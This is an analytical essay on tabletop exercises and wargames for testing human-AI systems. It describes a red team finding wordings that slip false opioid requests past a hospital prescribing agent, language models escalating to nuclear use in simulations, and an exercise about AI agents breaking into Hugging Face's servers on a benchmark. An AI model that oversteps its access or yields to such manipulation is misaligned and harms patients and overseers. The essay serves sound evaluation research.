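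The scenario centred on FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding and government backing. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run. Government pressure on FlowGPT's developer was then of little use.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because they had no agreed threshold for telling the two apart. They were also reluctant to act against a company that the state had promoted, because doing so would have meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. They disagreed about how widely to share intelligence with other countries. These findings are all about government, and most would apply equally if the company had been a chemical company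 or a bank.

Their dependence on the developer is more relevant to human-AI systems. The officials supervising the model had no trustworthy way to assess it themselves, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them about its risks, and the developer had an interest in keeping the model on the market. This resembles the missing information in the hospital, although here the gap lies between two organisations and nobody in the exercise used the model.

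The value of that finding depends on where the gap came from. If the officials were describing their own ministries, they reported a real weakness, which someone could confirm by asking each ministry who would test a dangerous model and how soon. If the scenario gave them no independent assessment, the weakness was part of the script, and the officials found only that they disliked it. The similar conclusions from three countries are weaker confirmation than they look, because all three groups played the same script.

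### Exercises with few published results

The US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI incidents, held in June 2024 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is now mainly of historical interest. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, practising how to share information during a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Officials from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not disclose what the simulated incident was. Such secrecy is standard and may encourage participants to be frank, but it means outsiders can judge only the stated purpose, which was coordination between organisations.

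Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

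According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow a disaster. That tests political strategy. To test whether its night staff could recognise and stop a misbehaving agent, a company would need a different exercise with different participants. The companies may well run such exercises too, but Curi's report gives no participants, scenarios or results from which to judge.

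### What participants cannot show by talking

The main weakness of a tabletop exercise is that people only say what they would do, and the AI does only what the scenario's author wrote. Participants are unlikely to say that they would read only the first line of an answer, and the users in Bean and colleagues' medical trial probably would not have predicted how many good suggestions they would fail to use. An inject also already contains the important facts, as the questions in a static evaluation do.

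Tabletop exercises will therefore mostly fail to reveal over-reliance, miscommunication and fading vigilance. A pharmacist who has come to a meeting about AI failures is about as alert to them as she will ever be. If she says she would check all 64 prescriptions before midnight, the organisers learn only that she thinks she should. They need a drill with the working system to find out whether she could.

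Defenders of the method can reply that tabletop exercises still reveal gaps in authority and knowledge. An IT officer who does not know during an afternoon exercise whether suspending the agent restores the old doses will not know during a real incident at midnight either. The exercise can reveal this even if its simulated agent is crude, because the gap is in what hospital staff know. Organisers can also check the finding afterwards against the rota, the contract and the software manual.

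The reply is right about that kind of failure, which suggests that some answers deserve more weight than others. "I don't know who can stop it" is good evidence of a gap, at least once the organisers have confirmed that no absent colleague knows, but "I would stop it at once" is poor evidence that the gap has gone. The weakness also matters less when the real job is discussion. Ministers in a crisis sit round a table and argue, so the officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercise were demonstrating the failure itself when they lost time debating whether they had a crisis. Discussion is a much poorer substitute for the work of a doctor reading a screen on a busy ward.

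The author's control over the AI is harder to work around, though involving more people in the writing helps a little. One paper in Vykopal and colleagues' 2024 review argues for building exercises around unsolved problems that participants bring. A night nurse who has watched the agent for six months could probably supply stranger and more useful injects than a consultant.

### Evidence from research reviews

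Research on whether tabletop exercises work comes mostly from disaster medicine, public health and cybersecurity, and it mostly asks whether participants learned something. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond to mass-casualty incidents. Ten measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning, and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two looked at behaviour afterwards, and three at results for the organisation. (A study could count under several headings.)

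Skryabina and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed health workers who had responded to three attacks in Britain in 2017, including the Manchester Arena bombing, and then interviewed some of them about which parts of their training had helped. Prashanth and colleagues count the study as evidence that staff used what they had practised. It is some of the best evidence available, but it relies on the responders' own accounts, and people who coped well may credit an exercise whether or not it helped.

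The most encouraging result on finding failures comes from an earlier scoping review by Skryabina and colleagues (2017). In the studies it covered, the most commonly reported benefits to organisations were finding gaps in plans and procedures and having a chance to share lessons. Evidence of long-term effects was very limited. A count of the gaps an exercise found also doesn't show whether anyone closed them or how many others it missed.

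The studies are often weak. Only 6 of the 15 in the review by Chambers and colleagues gave enough detail to satisfy more than half of the quality criteria. Vykopal and colleagues selected 14 relevant papers from 140 on cybersecurity and related exercises for their 2024 review. Six of the 14 discussed evaluating the exercise itself, and none reported using a specific research method to do it. Many evaluations consist of the organisers' own reflections and a questionnaire, and organisers seldom conclude that their exercise was a waste of time.

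Some evidence supports keeping exercises simple. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that simplified hospital simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, at much lower cost. Their result concerns skills such as teamwork and triage, where most of what a trainee has to deal with comes from the other people in the room. Extending it to AI would be risky, because a simplified simulation may leave out the model behaviour that causes the trouble.

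Planting a known gap and counting how many groups find it would test tabletops more directly as a search method. The hospital could invite several night teams, tell none of them that the agent's warnings go to an unread inbox, and record which teams ask where the warnings go. If two teams out of ten asked, the hospital would have a rough idea of how much reassurance to take from an exercise that finds no gaps.

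## Wargames with human players

Nobody in the hospital's tabletop exercise had a reason to work around the night team's decisions. A wargame adds players who do, so it can produce situations that its designer never wrote. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), game designer Yuna Huh Wong explains why this is useful by citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that even very clever people cannot list things that have never occurred to them. Another team with a different aim may easily think of those things.

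### One turn

Suppose the hospital lets its agent approve routine repeat prescriptions at night. A Blue team of a pharmacist, a doctor and a manager sets the rules for which requests the agent may handle and which go to the pharmacist on duty. Two people on a Red team play a dealer who wants opioids to sell. Each turn has four steps.

1. **Information.** Each side learns only what it would know in real life. Blue hears that 40 requests came in last night and that ten went to the pharmacist. Red gets the request form and a single refusal.
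2. **Decision.** Both sides write orders without seeing the other's. Blue sends any opioid request that mentions a lost packet to the pharmacist. Red submits 25 requests under different names, each giving a slightly different reason.
3. **Adjudication.** An umpire works out the result. Twelve of Red's requests mention a lost packet and join the pharmacist's queue. The umpire rules that the agent approves four of the other 13 and refuses nine.
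4. **New situation.** Red learns which four wordings worked. Blue learns only that the pharmacist's queue has grown from ten to 22 and that patients are complaining.

On the next turn, Blue lets the agent handle more of the requests to shorten the queue, and Red sends more requests like the four that got through. The dealer cannot change the hospital's rules, but the number of requests has led Blue to loosen them, which Red may not have intended. A red team attacking the agent alone could have found the four wordings, but it would have missed the queue's effect on Blue's decisions.

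Professional games follow the same cycle more slowly. At the US Naval War College, according to Compton and colleagues, expert umpires debate each clash and sometimes roll dice to settle it. In a course described in War Room (2026), an outlet of the US Army War College, students ended each turn with a 30-minute briefing, a map and a written plan of five to ten pages. A faculty member told them the main results immediately, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. Written plans are tedious to produce, but they record what each team believed before it knew the result, as the slips of paper did in the hospital's tabletop exercise.

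### Rules and umpires

Umpires can apply fixed rules, such as a table of the odds that a missile hits a ship, or use their own judgement. Most games combine the two methods, which produce different kinds of error.

Fixed rules apply equally to every team, and experts can check them before play starts. However, any mistake in them recurs in every game. Suppose that under the hospital's rulebook the agent stops 90% of false requests, when the true figure is 60%. A dealer who sends five requests would get at least one through 41% of the time in the game (1 − 0.9⁵) and 92% in reality (1 − 0.6⁵). Ten games played under this rulebook would probably produce quite similar results, and the organisers might take that as a reason to trust them.

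The same problem affects a pair of RAND games about robot vehicles. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop game to battles between small American and Russian units. Participants played a baseline game and a game with AI. The rules of the AI game covered remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous vehicles and vehicles whose AI helped the crew follow the battle. The enemy could easily exploit weaknesses in the remotely operated vehicles. However, the designers had written vulnerability to countermeasures such as jamming into the rules, so this result may partly restate their own assumptions.

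How the players used the vehicles is more informative. They used them as armed scouts and often, openly, as bait. An engineer writing requirements for such a vehicle would want to know that commanders may send it forward to be shot at, because that affects how much it should cost and what secrets it can carry. Players on both sides also discussed the machines' limitations during play and changed how they used them as a result. The word "experiment" in the title is a little too strong, though, because with only one game in each condition, any difference between the two could be due to the AI, the dice or practice.

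Umpires who use judgement can rule on moves that nobody foresaw, which is necessary in a game meant to uncover surprises. Compton and colleagues add that players can question an umpire's reasoning, whereas they tend to accept a computer model's ruling without argument. But Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, writes that umpires often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game to suit their teaching or research without admitting it. Both accounts are plausible, since players can challenge an umpire's reasoning only if they have time to ask for it, and during a game they seldom do.

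AI makes an umpire's job harder because there is little evidence to base a ruling on. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, describe this problem in games about cyberattacks. There are no agreed figures for what a cyber weapon will do, so umpires may have to make up numbers on the spot. The systems also change between games. For example, the finance industry rapidly took up cloud computing between the Naval War College's 2017 and 2019 games about critical infrastructure. An AI supplier can change its model in an afternoon, and last month's figure for how often the model acts on a false request may then no longer apply.

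Kollars and Schechter advise organisers to be open about how they adjudicate. For common types of combat, the Naval War College brings experts together beforehand to agree on the odds, then puts them into tables for the umpires. The hospital could handle part of the problem more simply by typing Red's 25 requests into the actual agent. The umpire would then need to judge only the human side, such as how long the pharmacist takes to clear a queue of 22.

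### A war fought partly by machines

Organisers run an exploratory wargame once or a few times to see what could happen. The best-known example about autonomous weapons is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game is set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would cause a conflict to escalate at machine speed.

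Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's moves in December 2020. Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China then announced that it would put pressure on Japan, and on its AI's instructions it blockaded one port with a single destroyer. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

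China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at both fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. If play had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

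Before the game, the designers had speculated that machines might destroy one another without anybody caring much. The first human deaths, Wong told RAND, turned it into a different game. China's attacks on uncrewed craft may have seemed low-risk to China, but they brought out submarine hunters, whose target was crewed. No single player had chosen that outcome, and a scriptwriter could have included this sequence only by thinking of it beforehand.

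RAND's summary concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. That conclusion needs some caution because people imagined what the machines would do, as they do for the agent in a tabletop exercise. The game is better evidence about how people react to machines. The Americans saw an enemy action that made no sense to them and that no person had intended. Their confusion differed from the kind nurses can have about their own software, because this system belonged to the other side.

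Players also used the autonomy settings on their weapons, which determine who approves a shot, to signal resolve to the enemy. China's mild response to the naval exercises leaves it unclear whether the signal got through. This finding is useful to engineers and safety officers because someone may switch off human approval for reasons unrelated to how well the machine works without it.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account attributes the escalation to a mismatch between the two sides: China left many decisions to AI but put people in its vessels, while its opponents kept people in charge of decisions and sent uncrewed machines. This explanation is plausible, but the sides also had different aims, equipment and players, so a single game cannot show which difference caused the escalation. To find out, organisers would have to replay the game with only one thing changed.

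### Experimental wargames

In an experimental wargame, many groups play the same scenario and the organisers vary one feature. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue for using games to study rare events. According to Tecott, they argue that games absorb people more than surveys do, use players who resemble real decision-makers, let players argue with each other and make them face the consequences of their choices. Players' behaviour should therefore be closer than survey answers to what they would do in a crisis. Tecott replies that it may still be far from what they would do when the real stakes are cities and millions of lives. The gap should be smaller in games about everyday work, such as one in which a pharmacist plays a pharmacist with a long queue.

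In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for all teams.

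| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to recover wreckage or remains by force | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Three of the seven teams proposed strikes, and all three were in the group that had lost a crewed aircraft. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of random assignment putting all three in that group would have been 1 in 35. That is striking for seven teams, but Lin-Greenberg rightly relies more on what the players said than on the count. Players who had lost a drone joked about it and worried that a strike would start a war, while those who had lost a crew talked about looking weak and about never leaving bodies behind.

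He then surveyed 158 military officers using a similar scenario. They favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed one, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths cannot explain the whole difference. The experiment tests the effect of removing the crew. It doesn't show how people respond when AI makes the decisions, because a person flies a Predator by remote control.

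Lin-Greenberg kept this comparison clean by giving the teams a prepared scenario instead of an opponent, so no umpire's ruling on a clash between teams could bias the result. On a strict definition, that makes it a tabletop exercise with random assignment. The design also can't show how Katunia would respond. A state that sees America react mildly to losing one drone might shoot down more, and Lin-Greenberg reports finding this tendency in a separate wargame. He also expects restraint to weaken as losses mount. That fits the RAND game, in which Japan and the United States sank the crewed submarine after losing a series of machines.

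Another experiment varied what players knew about their opponent's AI. For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington ran two sessions in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised one nuclear power in a crisis with another. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other read that these were unknown. Unknown to the players, the rival's moves followed a script that grew more aggressive each round. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24.

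The choices of the two groups showed no statistically significant difference, and over 60% of players in each combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the evidence is weak. If the groups were of equal size, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 75% of one group and 25% of the other choosing a given option. In the discussions, however, players who knew nothing about the rival's AI put more effort into contacting the rival's leaders directly, and said the crisis would be more stable if both sides understood each other's AI. The menu of options may have been too coarse to capture this difference.

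### What standardising removes

The main objection to experimental wargames is that making games comparable takes away the freedom that produces surprises. A menu of 24 options contains only what the designers thought of, and a scripted rival cannot exploit a mistake. *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (Military Times, 2019) gives an example from Lin-Greenberg's research, in which players had to choose between sending a crewed bomber and an uncrewed one with similar abilities. Some chose the crewed bomber because risking a crew showed commitment, but many teams asked to send both. Nobody would have learned that players saw the two choices as sending different messages if the form had allowed only one answer.

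Compton and colleagues argue that demanding numbers from a wargame is like criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They see the value of a wargame in what commanders do when a carrier sinks or a plan fails. By contrast, in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) complain that wargaming's guild-like communities have often resisted advances in social science. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also object that most games described as analytic have no controls, even though the players and umpires vary from game to game.

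Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that experimental games need not be rigid, because chess has strict rules and still leaves room for great creativity. Chess players do constantly surprise each other within those rules, but they never discover that the game left out something important. The failures that matter most to a hospital may involve a person or procedure that the wargame's designer forgot to include.

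The two kinds of game therefore serve different purposes, and it makes sense to play the exploratory one first. The hospital could let several pairs of teams play the dealer scenario with few restrictions. Once the flooded queue had appeared, organisers could write it into a fixed scenario, give half the new teams a second night pharmacist, and count how many teams in each half loosened the rules. This second game would probably find nothing new, but it could show whether hiring a pharmacist helps.

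### Players with an AI adviser

The obvious feature to vary is whether players have an AI adviser, as Rautenbach proposes for nuclear crises, but few published results exist yet. Some experiments vary what players read about AI without giving them any to use. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the study compared them with simulated players. Organisers randomly told teams that an AI weapon's accuracy and its crew's training were high or low, and later that it had malfunctioned. This design can show how people react to a reputation for accuracy, but like the CSIS game, it cannot show whether they would notice a bad recommendation on a screen.

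A newer study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), comes closer to real use because it examined people's decisions with a detailed replica of an AI system that advises on military targets. Unlike a briefing sheet, a faithful replica can reproduce how much of the system's reasoning is visible and the order in which advice appears, which was what mattered in the hospital's first overdose.

Armed forces have begun using AI throughout their wargames. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on 28 November 2025 to find out whether people and AI can work together. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that organisers put AI into every part of the game at once. This is a reasonable way to look for problems, since some may arise between the parts, but it makes it hard to tell which use of AI helped or hurt. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports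 that AI raised throughput in a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college. Players who produce more plans may check each one less, so organisers should count missed errors as well as measure throughput.

To test reliance on an adviser, organisers need to know when its advice is wrong. The hospital could recruit 30 Blue teams for the scenario with the flooded queue. Ten would play without an adviser, ten with one that recommends keeping the rules and calling in a second pharmacist, and ten with one that recommends loosening the rules, in equally confident language. If four teams loosened the rules without advice and eight did so after bad advice, the hospital would have some evidence that the adviser can lead people into a mistake. If teams with good advice did no better than teams with none, they may be ignoring it. The organisers would have to script Red's moves so that all 30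 teams faced the same pressure, which would limit Red's freedom.

### Pausing play to question the players

Observers of a game can see what players did, but often can't tell what they knew at the time. Blue might have loosened its rules because it misunderstood the agent, or because it understood the risk and decided to take it. A better display would help in the first case but not the second. The simplest way to find out which happened is to stop the game and ask the players.

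*A Wargame-Augmented Knowledge Elicitation Method for the Agile Development of Novel Systems* (2020) describes a wargaming procedure that researchers at the company Sonalysts and the US Naval Undersea Warfare Center developed to design screens for a machine that did not yet exist. Interviews were of limited use because nobody had operated such a machine. The researchers ran two games using paper boards, dice and sticky notes. Each game had six to eight participants and lasted four to six hours.

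Each game covered three phases of a mission. In each phase, participants worked together and thought aloud while a game master, who knew the true situation, answered their requests for information. Facilitators wrote each request on a note of one colour and each assumption made by the players or the game master on a note of another. They also introduced equipment failures and changes in the environment to see what people needed to cope.

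When the phase ended, the facilitators stopped play, read back the notes and corrected mistakes. They also asked why the players had wanted each piece of information and what else they might need in slightly different circumstances. The paper illustrates this with someone driving home who gets a flat tyre and asks a passer-by for help. When asked, the driver might say that they would have phoned instead in bad weather. An observer who only watched would have concluded that the driver didn't need a phone.

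After the final phase, participants sorted the notes, separating what they wanted on the new screen from what they would rather hear from a colleague or look up on another system. They then chose the most important items and charted them by how often they would need them and how much depended on them. The researchers suggest using the same kind of chart for assumptions, plotting how likely each is to hold against how much the result would change if it did not. An assumption is a good candidate for the next test if it is doubtful and the result depends heavily on it.

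The games turned up unusual situations that neither users nor engineers had identified, and the designers dealt with them before testing the screen with users. Participants also kept some information off the screen, so the developers avoided building features that nobody wanted. The evidence for these benefits is the developers' own account of two events. The developers had also surveyed 50 participants in earlier, similar games, and people who found the sessions more fun tended to rate them as more useful (a correlation of 0.66). Enjoyment may have helped people think, or may only have led them to give higher ratings.

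Several of the practical problems would recur with AI. Participants tended to reason about familiar equipment until a facilitator steered them back to the new system. Hospital staff might similarly treat an AI agent as a faster version of their old software. Some participants let others do the work. People also held back because of rank, as they do in tabletop exercises, and the researchers dealt with this partly by asking the most junior person to begin the analysis.

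In the hospital's game, an organiser could stop after the first turn and ask each member of Blue to write down what the agent does with a request it cannot classify. If the pharmacist believes the agent forwards such requests to her when it actually refuses them, the organisers have found a misunderstanding before anyone knows whether it will matter. But the question also draws her attention to these requests, and she will probably play the next turn more carefully than she would work an ordinary night. Asking the same questions at every pause, including some about parts of the system that work properly, makes the hint less obvious. Letting some teams play without pauses would show how much the questions changed the way the others played.

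## Wargames in which AI models play or judge

The hospital's dealer game needs a Red team, a Blue team and an umpire. A language model could fill any of these roles or advise a human player. Its role determines how much human-AI interaction is left to observe.

Using a model as an adviser leaves the most human-AI interaction to observe, because the pharmacist decides what to ask it and whether to follow the answer. If a model plays the dealer against a real night team, the organisers can still watch the team loosen its rules as the queue grows. If models play both sides, the game tests only the models. A model playing the pharmacist is a simulated user and has the same weaknesses as simulated users in ordinary tests. When a model is the umpire, the players are bound by its rulings, but the organisers will learn how people respond to an AI's judgement only if players can see its reasons and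 object.

### Models playing models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five AI models in charge of nations in a simulated conflict, with no human oversight. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's AI institute, describes the models' behaviour as escalatory and hard to predict. It also reports that the worst of the five was the only one not trained on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but people still disagree about why models escalate.

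*Human vs. Machine*, from the same year, compared simulated players with humans, which Rivera's study did not. Its 107 experts and the simulated players made the same 21 yes-or-no choices, and their answers overlapped heavily. But according to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both results can be true, since the models could match the experts on most choices and still differ on one that leads to war.

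Payne's experiment prompted the current debate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A formula moved territory towards the side that took the more extreme action, and a large enough territorial lead won the game.

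| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in every game except GPT-5.2's game against itself, or 20 of the 21 games. This count may be slightly too high, because it includes every action at or above the first nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of the higher actions are threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one.

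Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 was not cautious in those games either, as one of its original choices was a campaign of several nuclear strikes. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a safety test without deadlines would have made it look far more restrained.

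### Why the models escalated

League and Dawson expected similar results when they ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, but their models avoided war. The models still found ways out of the crisis after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used these weapons only when Red's instructions set the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation, rather than the models' dispositions. But they ran each version only a few times. If a model used nuclear weapons in half of its games, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that it used none in three games.

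*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) reports on a simulated crisis between two invented countries whose leaders were played by language models. The games ran on Snow Globe, an open-source system for wargames played in words, built by a laboratory at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The crisis was run 20 times for each of three combinations of goals. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of the 20 games when both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, in 4 when one leader was instructed to put national aims ahead of peace, and in 14 when both were. A model also decided the outcomes and was instructed to include unexpected consequences, so this umpire may have started some of the wars.

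Payne's setup also gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In the briefing for one scenario, they were told that "Success requires decisive nuclear action", and in several others that backing down would bring disaster. This makes it less surprising that no model made a concession. The formula also gave threats against cities much less weight until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one first. The models had no access to the numbers in the formula, but they did have the results of earlier turns.

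These incentives don't explain the differences between models. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini's game reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. The models must have contributed to this difference unless it was due to chance, which a single game per pairing can't rule out.

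*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' failure to de-escalate to the text they learn from. Classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but on its own it implies that every model would be hawkish, and Snow Globe's developers found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned character should not have.

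Later training may account for some of that variation. Payne suspects that human feedback taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. This fits the bad behaviour of the one model in Rivera's study that had no such training. Panda and Reddie describe Payne's hypothesis as the opposite, that feedback training produces escalation. The effect of Payne's deadlines can't settle the matter, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, including one about an imminent nuclear attack.

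Experimenters could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) does this in a much simpler game for three AI agents, varying only the rule for who suffers the consequences and repeating the test with seven models. Unlike Payne's game, League and Dawson's let the models set their own goals and describe any move they liked. Testing all four combinations of these two features with three models, and running each model 20 times per combination, would take 240 games, which is practical with AI players but not with generals.

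### The same umpire, twice

In Rivera's study and in Snow Globe, a model also decided what happened after each move. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much such rulings vary, using 378 moves from nine recorded games. The games were about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The players followed a script, which gave each move a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against it. An umpire turned these into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the move succeeded. Epstein had AI judges rule on the same moves, in the same order and with the same dice rolls. Apart from the judge itself, only the judge's earlier rulings in that game could differ, so changes in the results came from the judging.

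In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the move succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without the rulebook, set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the same move failed.

Epstein compared judges that started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it with judges that set their own. Each judge ruled on everything again about six weeks later.

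| Share of results that differed | Judge adjusts the rulebook's number | Judge sets its own number |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against its own earlier rulings | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against its own earlier rulings | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

A judge that started from a number in the rulebook was bound to be more consistent than one that set its own. Each game had 42 rulings. If the same judge ruled on a game again, about six or seven results would change if it set its own numbers, and one to three if it started from the rulebook. Switching to another company's model added only about three percentage points to the changes that the judges' own inconsistency would produce, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. An organiser choosing an AI umpire should therefore probably spend more time on the rulebook than on deciding which company's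 model to use.

Most of this variation does not show in the totals. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The panel's rulings were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's when its members disagreed widely. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

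Epstein then checked whether the changed rulings would alter the four findings that the exercise had published.

| Published finding | Rulings behind it | Games showing it under the rulebook | Games showing it under AI judges, including repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
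| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admit a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The third finding was the least secure. In the published result, the next agents resumed the work in two-thirds of the games, but with the panel judging, they resumed it in all of them. When Epstein reran the individual judges, the count rose for one judge and fell for three. A report could still conclude that the agents usually resumed the work, but not that they stopped in a third of the games.

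Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before worrying about the quality of the judge. This is good advice, though the fourth finding rested on even fewer rulings and hardly changed. The number of rulings indicates how vulnerable a finding is, but whether it changes also depends on how close those rulings were to going the other way.

These results do not show which rulings were right. Epstein did not have human umpires rule on the same moves, and human umpires might well have contradicted themselves just as often. The scripted players also could not react to a changed ruling. In a live game, one different result on the first turn can change every later decision, so whole games may diverge more than one would expect from these figures. Epstein founded the consultancy that ran the original exercise and sells others like it, so it would help if someone else repeated the test.

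### Speed and wider search

Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to run a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people would need at least 20 minutes. At those speeds, 240 runs would take four hours instead of 80. Snow Globe can also write the scenario and the injects, and people can take over any role.

Repetition is most useful for finding rare events. If a chain of decisions occurs in 2% of games, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 8% in four runs and about 98% in 200. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a similar aim in its Gamebreaker programme. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), the programme used AI to find imbalances in games and exploit their rules, in the hope of discovering strategies that human commanders might overlook.

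However, the search covers only moves that the models can produce, and the 2% is how often models make them, not how often people would. More output also means more checking. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), by an Australian wargamer, points out that someone who knows the subject must look for answers that are a bit too convenient and decide which of a thousand runs deserve a senior person's time.

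Snow Globe has also been used to give human players AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 game about a geopolitical crisis in which the CIA and In-Q-Tel gave six players assistants based on GPT-4o. Players could choose an assistant with a particular character, such as a pacifist or an aggressor. All the players consulted their assistants often and were generally receptive to the recommendations.

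Although the players praised the assistants, only one, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the rest, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but the countries in the game had invented names and little background, so the assistant made up many of the details. Brennan and colleagues regard this as an advantage in a game, but it makes the game a poor way to study reliance, because a player who accepts an invented fact may just be playing along.

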